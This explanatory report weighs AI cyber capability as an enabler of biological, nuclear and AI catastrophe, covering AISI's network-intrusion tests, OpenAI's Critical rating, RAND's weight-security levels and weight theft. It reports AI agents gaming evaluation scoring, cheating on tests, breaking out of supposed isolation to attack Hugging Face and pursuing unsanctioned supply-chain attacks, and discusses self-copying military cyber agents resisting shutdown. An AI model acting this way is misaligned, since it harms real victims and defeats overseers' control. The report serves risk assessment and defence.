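# Cyber Capability as an Enabler of Biological, Nuclear and AI-Related Catastrophe, and How to Count It in Severity

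## What does it mean to score cyber harm by its direct damage?

AI cyber capability is an AI system's skill at finding weaknesses in software and computer networks, and at exploiting or repairing them. A company can use such a system to find and fix a flaw in its own product, and an intruder can use the same system to build a zero-day exploit, a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. AI developers test for this skill because they consider it one of the few things that could contribute to a catastrophe, along with help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control over AI.

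Scoring cyber harm by its direct damage means adding up what attacks have broken, stopped and stolen. This is the obvious way to compare cyber with other dangers, and by this measure cyber is far less severe than a pandemic or a nuclear war. But the total doesn't count the ways a break-in can help someone cause either one.

### Severity, probability and what a break-in opens up

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by which steps, and what stands in the way. For example, a criminal gang might break into a hospital's network, lock the patient records and demand money, while offline copies of the records and staff who can work on paper would limit the harm. AI's contribution is measured as uplift, meaning how much a tool raises the attacker's chance of success compared with not having it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*,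 points out that "threat modelling" implies an attacker, which some AI risks lack, but this is not a drawback for break-ins because they involve one.

Severity is how bad an outcome is if it happens. Expected harm is severity multiplied by probability. For example, a hypothetical event that kills 100 people every other year has an expected harm of 50 deaths a year. Another that would kill 10 million people, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year, has an expected harm of 100 deaths a year. The second event is 100,000 times as severe, but its expected harm is only twice as large. An argument over which danger is "worse" can't be settled until both sides say which quantity they mean. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, uses a security formula with the same structure, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. Consequence corresponds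 to severity, and threat times vulnerability corresponds roughly to probability.

Suppose a thief breaks into the caretaker's office in a block of flats and takes only the master key. The direct damage is a broken lock, perhaps a hundred dollars. A week later, somebody uses the key to enter a flat at night and attacks the tenant. An insurer could accurately record the break-in as a $100 loss and still learn almost nothing about how dangerous it was.

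The direct damage of a cyberattack is the deaths, injuries and losses that the attack itself causes, for instance by shutting down a hospital or a company. Enabled harm is harm from another kind of event, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, that the attack made more likely or worse. Direct damage is easier to count because it has already happened, whereas stealing weapon designs, for example, raises the probability of a catastrophe even if nobody ever uses them.

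### The direct record

The most often cited attack is NotPetya, malware that spread in 2017 from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm to large companies around the world. Britain and the United States both blamed the Russian military, and Axios, in *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), reported that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million while ports closed worldwide. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. The usual figure for the total damage is the White House's estimate of $10 billion.

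Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, judges that estimate the most credible one available, but acknowledges that this means little. He looked for every widespread cyber event since 1998 that cost more than $800 million in today's money and found 24. He collected 93 estimates for these events from 20 sources, many of them popular list articles. For ten of the events, he had only a single figure or the same figure repeated. One rival estimate for NotPetya, $8 billion, came from an off-the-cuff remark he had made himself at an insurance workshop.

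WannaCry, also in 2017, disabled hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries, some of them in hospitals, according to a White House briefing that year. A table in *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, by the insurance-data firm Verisk, lists WannaCry's cost as $4 billion. The costliest event in the table is the Mydoom worm of 2004, at $38 billion.

The combined cost of these events is modest. Johansmeyer's slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026) put the total since 1998 at about $350 billion, adjusted for inflation, while natural disasters cost $635.8 billion in 2024 alone. The comparison somewhat understates cyber losses because his total excludes smaller crimes and large attacks on a single victim, such as the Equifax breach of 2017. A low total also supports his own argument. He is a reinsurance broker whose research argues that exaggerated fear of cyber war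 keeps capital away from cyber insurance. Still, even if his total were doubled or tripled, cyber losses would be modest by comparison.

Financial losses are a poor proxy for deaths, and the best evidence on deaths comes from hospitals. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examines 74 ransomware attacks (attacks that lock a victim's systems until it pays) on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Using claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, the researchers compared the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but outside the same hospital market, before and during each attack. Patient numbers fell by about a fifth in the first week. Among patients already in an attacked hospital when the attack began, the death rate rose by 34 to 38 percent, according to the published version's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's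 *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The researchers found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals that took in the displaced patients.

Cyberattacks do kill, but the extra deaths were among people already in a hospital when the attack on it began, and only about four percent of US hospitals suffered an attack in those six years. The toll therefore cannot come anywhere near the millions.

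NotPetya also offers a small real-world version of the stolen master key. One of the two tools that it used to spread had leaked from the US National Security Agency, as the industry blog SmarterMSP recounts. The leak itself shut down no ports and no factories, so a score for its direct damage would be close to zero. How much of the later $10 billion to put down to it is harder to say. Microsoft had repaired the flaw months earlier, and NotPetya's second tool worked even on repaired machines, so some of the damage would probably have happened anyway. (Strictly this is one cyber event feeding another, and so falls outside the definition of enabled harm.)

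### Beside a pandemic and a nuclear war

The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, including people killed by the virus and people who died because health systems were overwhelmed. The usual estimate for the 1918 influenza pandemic is about 50 million deaths.

Estimates of deaths from nuclear war come from simulations. Using climate, crop and fishery models, researchers concluded that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion. In the larger war, 4,400 warheads kill about 360 million people directly. Soot from burning cities then darkens and cools the planet, harvests collapse, and more than 5 billion others have no food by the end of the second year. The results depend on several assumptions, including that countries stop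 trading food with one another and that cities burn as modeled.

These numbers are why many people rank cyber third. The worst cyber events on record cost tens of billions of dollars, and those totals leave out deaths. Companies can usually restore their systems within weeks, whereas deaths are irreversible. The gap remains when the money is converted into lives. At $10 million per life, a round number near the ones US regulators use, Johansmeyer's $350 billion is worth 35,000 lives over 27 years, while COVID-19 killed more than 400 times as many people in two. The gap also remains after accounting for the fact that cyber damage is frequent and nuclear war has not happened. The cyber total comes to about 1,300 lives a year, and a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would match that in expected harm if its probability were only one in four million a year. Few people who study nuclear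 war would put the chance that low.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the cyber figure comes from past events and the nuclear figure comes from a model of a possible war. A modelled cyberattack would be a fairer comparison, and the insurance market Lloyd's of London has commissioned some such models. One from 2023 put the loss from a broad attack on the global financial system at $3.5 trillion over five years. Another, from 2015, estimated that an attack causing a blackout in the northeastern United States would cost from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. Johansmeyer is skeptical of such extrapolations because the underlying data are so thin. Even at face value, both estimates are well below the nuclear one.

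The second imbalance matters more. The nuclear and pandemic estimates include harm several steps beyond the event, while the cyber total mostly counts only losses in the victim's own accounts. Over nine in ten of the deaths in the modelled US–Russian war come from famine, mostly in countries that no warhead hits, and nobody proposes to leave those deaths out when scoring nuclear war. The pandemic figure likewise includes people who died because hospitals were full.

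### First-order harm that depends on the target

Chin's paper is one of the few that systematically classify cyber offence alongside other AI catastrophes. Chin classifies six risks along seven dimensions, including who or what causes the harm, whether the causal path is linear, and whether the harm is first-order or second-order. Chin defines second-order harms as unintended consequences of an earlier effect, such as political breakdown after automation causes mass unemployment.

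Chin classifies cyber offence as intentional, linear and first-order. Its entry differs from the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only on intent, because Chin assumes humans are behind a weapons attack, while a cyberattack could in theory run from start to finish without any. Of the six risks, Chin labels only geopolitical conflict second-order.

That classification alone would support scoring cyber by its direct damage, but Chin adds that cyber's path to harm is less direct than the weapons' because the harm depends on the target. Releasing a biological agent makes people ill, while a cyberattack may lead to a failed power grid, a broken supply chain or a sharper international conflict. Chin's historical parallel is Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly wrecked 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The property loss was minor, and people remember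 the attack because the centrifuges enriched uranium.

Enabled harm does not fit well on either side of Chin's line. A thief who copies an AI model to build a weapon intends the later deaths, so they are not second-order by the paper's definition, but they are not the immediate result of the theft either. Chin acknowledges that real risks interact, and gives the example of a regime in an AI race that uses a cyberattack against another country's autonomous weapons. The paper assigns no probabilities or severities to any of its six risks, so it can show that cyber harm varies with the target, but not by how much.

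### The case that cyber weapons could be catastrophic alone

Dubber and Lazar (2025) reject the low ranking without appealing to pandemics or nuclear war. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* is about fully autonomous AI agents that states build to plan and carry out cyber operations. They think these agents have been overlooked by both AI safety researchers, who worry about superintelligence, and military ethicists, who worry about killer robots.

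Their argument has two main steps. The first is that states will point such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because the threat of mass disruption gives them leverage over rivals, and that competition will push states to deploy the agents before testing them properly. A smaller power might even want an agent that retaliates automatically if its government falls. The second step is that an agent would be hard to stop if control failed. Unlike a rogue drone, it would not run out of fuel or ammunition, and if it had spread copies of itself across many networks, it would survive the loss of any one machine. Defenders could never be certain that they had found the last copy.

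Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle by citing WannaCry and NotPetya, which did more than $14 billion of damage with no capacity to adapt. Others object that an agent large enough to be dangerous would be too conspicuous to hide. Dubber and Lazar respond with several breaches in which intruders moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone noticed. They expect little from an international ban, because states cannot verify compliance without revealing the flaws they hope to exploit.

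The paper's argument is strongest on persistence. It is weaker on feasibility, as the paper partly concedes. In 2025 there was no public evidence known to its authors that anyone had deployed such an agent. The paper calls independent decision-making in the final stage of an attack the weakest link, and it acknowledges that running a large model in pieces across unreliable networks is hard. The argument is weakest on harm, for which the paper gives no death toll or probability. It uses the jurist Richard Posner's definition of catastrophe, which places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, with more than 200,000 dead, near the bottom of the scale. No cyberattack has come close to that. Long failures of water and power across a whole country might, but the paper mostly asserts this without working it out.

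If Dubber and Lazar are right, the direct-damage score for cyber is too low because the past is a bad guide to what autonomous attackers could do. The objection about the stolen key is separate and would hold even if cyberattacks never did more direct damage than they have so far.

### Three routes to a larger catastrophe

A cyber intrusion could lead to harm much worse than its direct damage in three ways. An intruder could copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and run it without the developer's safeguards to get help with a biological weapon or another destructive project. A break-in at a biological laboratory could yield knowledge or access that makes an outbreak more likely. Interference with nuclear command and control could lead a government to launch when it otherwise would not. Command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers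 and communications that governments use to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. *AI Convergence*, from the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, lists the exposure of nuclear arsenals to cyberattack among the ways AI could make nuclear use more likely.

In each case, official statistics would count the deaths under a pandemic or a war, and the cyberattack as a data theft or a network fault. How much of that harm should count toward the score for cyber? Would adding it raise cyber to the level of biological and nuclear risk, or leave it roughly where its record of direct damage would place it?

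## What can AI systems now do in cyber attack and cyber defence?

All three routes start with a break-in, so what AI adds depends first on how well AI systems can break in. The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested this skill since 2023. In April 2026, the strongest model it had tested took over a small, weakly defended network in three out of ten attempts. By the end of November, two newer models took over a much better protected network in every attempt they finished. No human defenders were watching either network, which limits what anyone can conclude.

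### Thirty-two steps through a simulated company

AISI's shorter tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well, scoring 71.4 percent to Mythos Preview's 68.6 percent on the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

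To compare models over time, AISI estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. The trend is least certain for the longest tasks, because AISI has only those six puzzles and few human timings for them. AISI does not present the trend as a forecast.

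Puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion needs many in a row, so AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI arranged the weaknesses so that each one leads to the next, and the model starts with access to the network.

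Mythos Preview went from start to finish in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten by AISI's later count, while Digital Watch reported an earlier count of two. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, and did so in three of ten attempts. The older version had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, not its industrial equipment.

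These test networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how well the model would do against well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a pass may overstate a model's skill.

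### A network with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. The test simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and each computer runs automated protection. A model starts without login credentials and has to gain administrative control of the research part.

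AISI planted no route to the goal in this test, unlike in The Last Ones. Reviewers from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

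GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solved the simulation in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, from September, solved it in all 11 runs it finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours reported in headlines, but its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Even $429 is less than a human specialist would usually charge for a day.

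Several features made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. The computers had no security updates from September 2026 or later. A router error, which AISI's review had missed, also let the models reach internal services without getting past the outer defences. The models still had no credentials, but the test did not measure whether they could get in from outside.

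The test was also harder than a real attack in some ways, because Zero Energy lacks the forgotten machines and careless employees found in real networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). AISI thinks that larger budgets, better software around the model or a human helper could all improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

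Haigh said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. That is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports, and much stronger than anyone could have defended in April.

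### OpenAI's own rating

On 6 August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capability, which roughly means being able to attack well-defended real systems without human help. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. In September, after automated benchmarks and expert assessments, it decided that Astra did reach the Critical level. It has since given the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in a safety document quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

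OpenAI's rating of its own model deserves some suspicion, since a reputation for powerful models helps sales, though the rating also brought the company pauses and extra controls. An outside test by the security company Irregular is a more useful check. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded at every individual challenge in simulated network attack, where GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 94 percent, and at every one in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 percent. The two models were practically equal at evading detection, at 52 and 51 percent. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

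That last finding is hard to reconcile with either OpenAI's rating or Zero Energy, probably partly because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. AISI's hardened network lacked a standard protection for passwords, and no one was on duty to respond to an alarm. Between one OpenAI model and the next, the ability to break in improved a good deal, but the evasion score, which measures going unnoticed, hardly improved. If that pattern holds, an alert security team offers more protection than one would conclude from the takeover counts. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from a research group at the US policy institute RAND, similarly argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders.

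### Hugging Face

In July 2026 a test spilled over into the real world. OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber evaluation when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other people. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's judgement was that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. (Astra was not involved, OpenAI said.)

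The attack on Hugging Face appears to be a real case of what Chin considered possible in theory, an attack with no human behind it. OpenAI learned only afterwards that its agents were involved, so it seems no person chose the target. A threat model that lists only criminals and hostile states as attackers would not have covered this attack.

AISI also found that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an examination of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for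 GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

Deliberate attackers use AI as well. According to The Jakarta Post, separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. These cases are better evidence that AI-assisted attacks happen than of how much AI contributed, because nobody can rerun the attacks without AI.

### The warning about encryption

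On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, warned that new discoveries by leading AI companies, alongside advances in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The agency told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to newer encryption designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it.

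AI companies privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption. The findings are not public, and a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, described their significance as unclear. The official who spoke to the paper would not name the companies. Anthropic had published a highly theoretical cryptographic result earlier that week, but the official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

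In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems. This is consistent with the urgent advice. Replacing encryption is slow and expensive, so an agency that expects a weakness to matter later has to start early. The NSA also said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it later. Upgrading encryption does not protect the copies they already have.

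However, the joint statement would still be true if the weakness threatened only a handful of targets, or would become usable only in a few years. A weakness that affects few targets poses little direct threat to ordinary citizens, but one well-chosen target could be enough for a cyber attack to enable a biological, nuclear or AI-related catastrophe. Nothing published shows that the discovery threatens such a target, but the statement does not rule it out.

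### Models that find flaws for the defender

Defenders are already using the same skill. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, Mythos Preview reportedly helped to identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser. An earlier round of testing with Claude Opus had found 22, of which 14 were of high severity. The severity of the 271 is not public, and a few serious flaws can matter more than hundreds of minor ones, so the counts alone do not show how much more useful the newer model was.

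Government defenders report similar gains. Chichester, an NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, said that AI was finding vulnerabilities in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. AISI's engineers have used leading models to search their own research platform for configuration mistakes. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes the NCSC's plan to use AI agents for national defence. The hardest requirement for the shield is reliability, because the owner of a system has to trust an agent enough to let it make significant changes in real time. Reliability matters less to attackers, because an intruder whose agent crashes a server can usually try again elsewhere.

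Defenders have some advantages. A software maker has its own source code and can search it for flaws before the product ships. Once everybody has installed a fix, no attacker can use that flaw. The companies with the strongest models can also give them to defenders first. OpenAI says it wants such models to help defenders find and address vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

The length of any head start for defenders depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. AISI found in 2026 that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. A joint British and American assessment found that another open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American ones. AISI cautions that open models may not reproduce the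 latest jumps on the same schedule, but Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Defenders therefore have months to use their advantage, and finding the flaws is only the first part of the work.

### Why the speed of patching decides the balance

A patch, an update that repairs a flaw, protects only the computers that install it. Attackers can also learn from the patch that the flaw exists, and often roughly where it is. After the patch is released, a user is exposed from the time attackers have a working attack until the user installs the patch.

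AI can make organisations that install updates quickly safer and slow ones less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into an attack. A browser that updates itself within a day is never exposed, but a laboratory that takes 90 days to update an instrument is exposed for 60. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the browser is still safe, but the laboratory's exposure rises to 88 days. If AI also helps software makers find three times as many flaws, the laboratory has three times as many patches to fall behind on, so part of its added risk comes from defenders' success in finding flaws.

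This is why the UK's NCSC now tells organisations to fix flaws in internet-exposed systems within hours, not days. Horne, the country's cybersecurity chief, said in Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026) that the time allowed for critical patches is "coming down to minutes". He added that AI would expose old technology that nobody can update. An interview published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes the biggest emerging risk as a divide between organisations that can use AI defensively and those that cannot. RAND researchers saw one AI model exploit the progress that a different model had already made in a target, and they warn that partly patched systems could be especially vulnerable.

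Laboratories have good reasons to be slow to update their software. A sequencing machine or a freezer controller may run on an old operating system that only the manufacturer can change, and staff may have to check an instrument again after each update before they can trust its results. The evidence for this is mostly by analogy with industrial control systems, which resemble the equipment that runs a building's ventilation and, according to the BCS interview, were often not designed with security in mind. Some laboratories may manage their instruments much better than this analogy implies.

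Military systems are slow to patch for other reasons. Their operators cannot easily switch them off for maintenance, and an untested change to a warning or weapons system could be more dangerous than the flaw it repairs. The NSA's December advice allows for such delays by telling agencies to isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix immediately.

Isolation can work very well, but only if it is set up correctly. In Zero Energy, a mistake in one router gave the models a path that the designers had not intended, even though security specialists had built the network and AISI had reviewed it. At Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated exchanged thousands of messages with one another. An organisation that relies on isolation because it cannot patch should assume that the isolation has gaps, and have someone watch for traffic that gets through.

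### How close the tests come to the three targets

None of the published tests simulates a biological laboratory, a developer's store of model weights or a nuclear command network. AISI's posts up to late October 2026 include work on cyber attacks and on biological AI tools, but no title or summary describes a test that combines an intrusion with any of these targets. Governments may have run such tests and kept them secret, as they would have reason to do, so the lack of published results is poor evidence of whether such attacks would succeed.

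These results are most relevant to laboratories. Zero Energy represents a research company whose valuable work sits in a separate part of its network, and a commercial or university laboratory could look much the same from the outside. Many laboratories are probably less well protected. If the newest models can break into some share of British companies, there is no obvious reason laboratories would be exempt. But the models stopped at administrative control of computers. Zero Energy contains no pathogen records, laboratory instruments or locked doors, so it provides no evidence about what an intruder could do next.

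The inference is weaker for model weights. A developer may also separate its most valuable files from its office network, and weights are so large that copying them out takes time, during which somebody may notice. Nobody was monitoring AISI's networks, and Irregular's evasion scores hardly changed. Hugging Face is the nearest real case, and it shows that AI agents can get into an AI company. But much of its business is sharing models with the public, so it is a poor guide to a developer that keeps its models secret. How well developers guard their weights is a separate question.

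The tests provide almost no evidence about nuclear command. Its networks use specialised equipment, governments keep their designs secret, and people assess warning signals before anyone orders a launch. A model solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and Irregular did not see a fully hardened target breached, but neither result shows whether a model could reach such a network. The results bear more directly on the contractors and suppliers who build and maintain the equipment, because their office networks are similar to those AISI simulated.

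## How could stolen model weights lead to biological or other mass harm?

For the theft of an AI model to lead to a biological attack, someone has to copy the model's weights, find hardware that can run them, use the model without the developer's safeguards, choose to build a weapon with its help, and succeed. Running the copy is fairly easy, and the theft removes most of the safeguards. The theft and the laboratory work are much harder. Stealing weights from a leading AI company probably takes a capable state or an insider. In the largest published trial, beginners with AI finished the core laboratory work no more often than beginners with only the internet.

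The people best able to steal a model are rarely those who would gain most from its help. A state with elite hackers also has biologists, while a small group that needs an AI system to explain basic laboratory technique is unlikely to get past a leading AI company's security.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for how well a company protects its weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and, at the extreme, a military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets.

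Nevo and colleagues then sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and defined a security level for each. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers in the matching category and all weaker ones.

| Level | Strongest attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the protection RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
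| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, insiders | Tightly controlled access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
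| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | Storage on a completely separate network, eight layers |

The same intelligence agency can fall into either of RAND's top two attacker categories, depending on how much priority it gives an operation. The fourth covers operations that leading agencies can carry out more than 100 times a year, and the fifth covers the few that the most capable states prioritize most. A developer whose model becomes valuable enough will therefore face a stronger attacker, even if no country's hackers improve.

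The experts also estimated how likely a single operation is to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. For example, RAND (2024) said when it announced the study that an amateur exploiting an existing flaw in the software a model runs on might have less than a 20 percent chance of success, and the most capable state more than 80 percent. These figures are pooled opinions, not measured success rates. Repeated attempts raise the odds, so an attacker with a 10 percent chance each time has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

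The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore a better guide to whether a company can keep out criminals than to whether it can keep out a major power. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. A first version of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has since appeared.

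AI may be making RAND's scale out of date. RAND matched its protective measures to what attackers could do in 2024, and a criminal gang with a good AI system may now be able to do what only a state group could do then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each used its Claude models to attack many victims. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If so, a company that met SL3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since would no longer meet it.

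### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters could not independently confirm the report, according to its story in Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She considers that level far too low to stop a state like China.

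If the assessments are right, the two companies can stop most criminals but not a determined state. They may also fail to stop a dishonest employee, because they are just below SL3, the level that is supposed to do so.

Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its August 2026 risk report, where it acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Mehta. This admission is better evidence than two anonymous sources, since Anthropic has nothing obvious to gain from appearing vulnerable. In the same report, Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, according to the security blog rud.is (2026). Anthropic presumably thinks, then, that something other than its security usually prevents theft from leading to a weapon.

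OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times was that protecting its models is a core priority and that it uses many layers of defence, some of them built on AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed that it needs to invest more against advanced state attackers, and called for cooperation with government. Rosen's suggested remedies are to cut systems off from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. All of them would slow the companies' research. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". (Some company and government rules already demand stronger weight security once a model crosses a biological capability threshold.)

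These assessments describe how well model weights are protected, and none reports a theft. The lack of a publicly known theft is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. A Meta model leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024. In both cases the source appears to have been someone with authorised access, not a hacker. Both leaks support the RAND experts' shared concern about insiders, and both made the model available to everyone, not just one thief.

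A company's own AI agents could also become a kind of insider, because they may work inside its network with an employee's permissions. In July 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs the model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. According to rud.is, AISI had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately provided internet access. Nobody reported that an agent tried to copy weights, but an agent that ignores the limits of a test might also ignore restrictions on access to the weights.

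### Copying the weights out and running them

In 2024, RAND estimated that a leading model's weights took up terabytes and expected them to grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes up two terabytes and the storage hardware limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second. Copying it out would take about 18 days, which would give a security team time to notice. Without that limit, a fast connection could copy it in less than an hour.

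RAND considers misuse "eminently feasible" once the weights are stolen. The thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, a model could write a 150,000-word book for about a dollar. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and someone who stole its weights would avoid that cost.

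The price per word doesn't include the cost of getting started. A very large model has to sit in the memory of many specialised chips at once, and a suitable server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A state can easily afford that. A smaller group could rent the chips, but the rental company might notice what the group was doing, and someone in the group would have to know how to set up the model. These obstacles might stop a careless amateur, but an amateur is unlikely to have stolen the weights.

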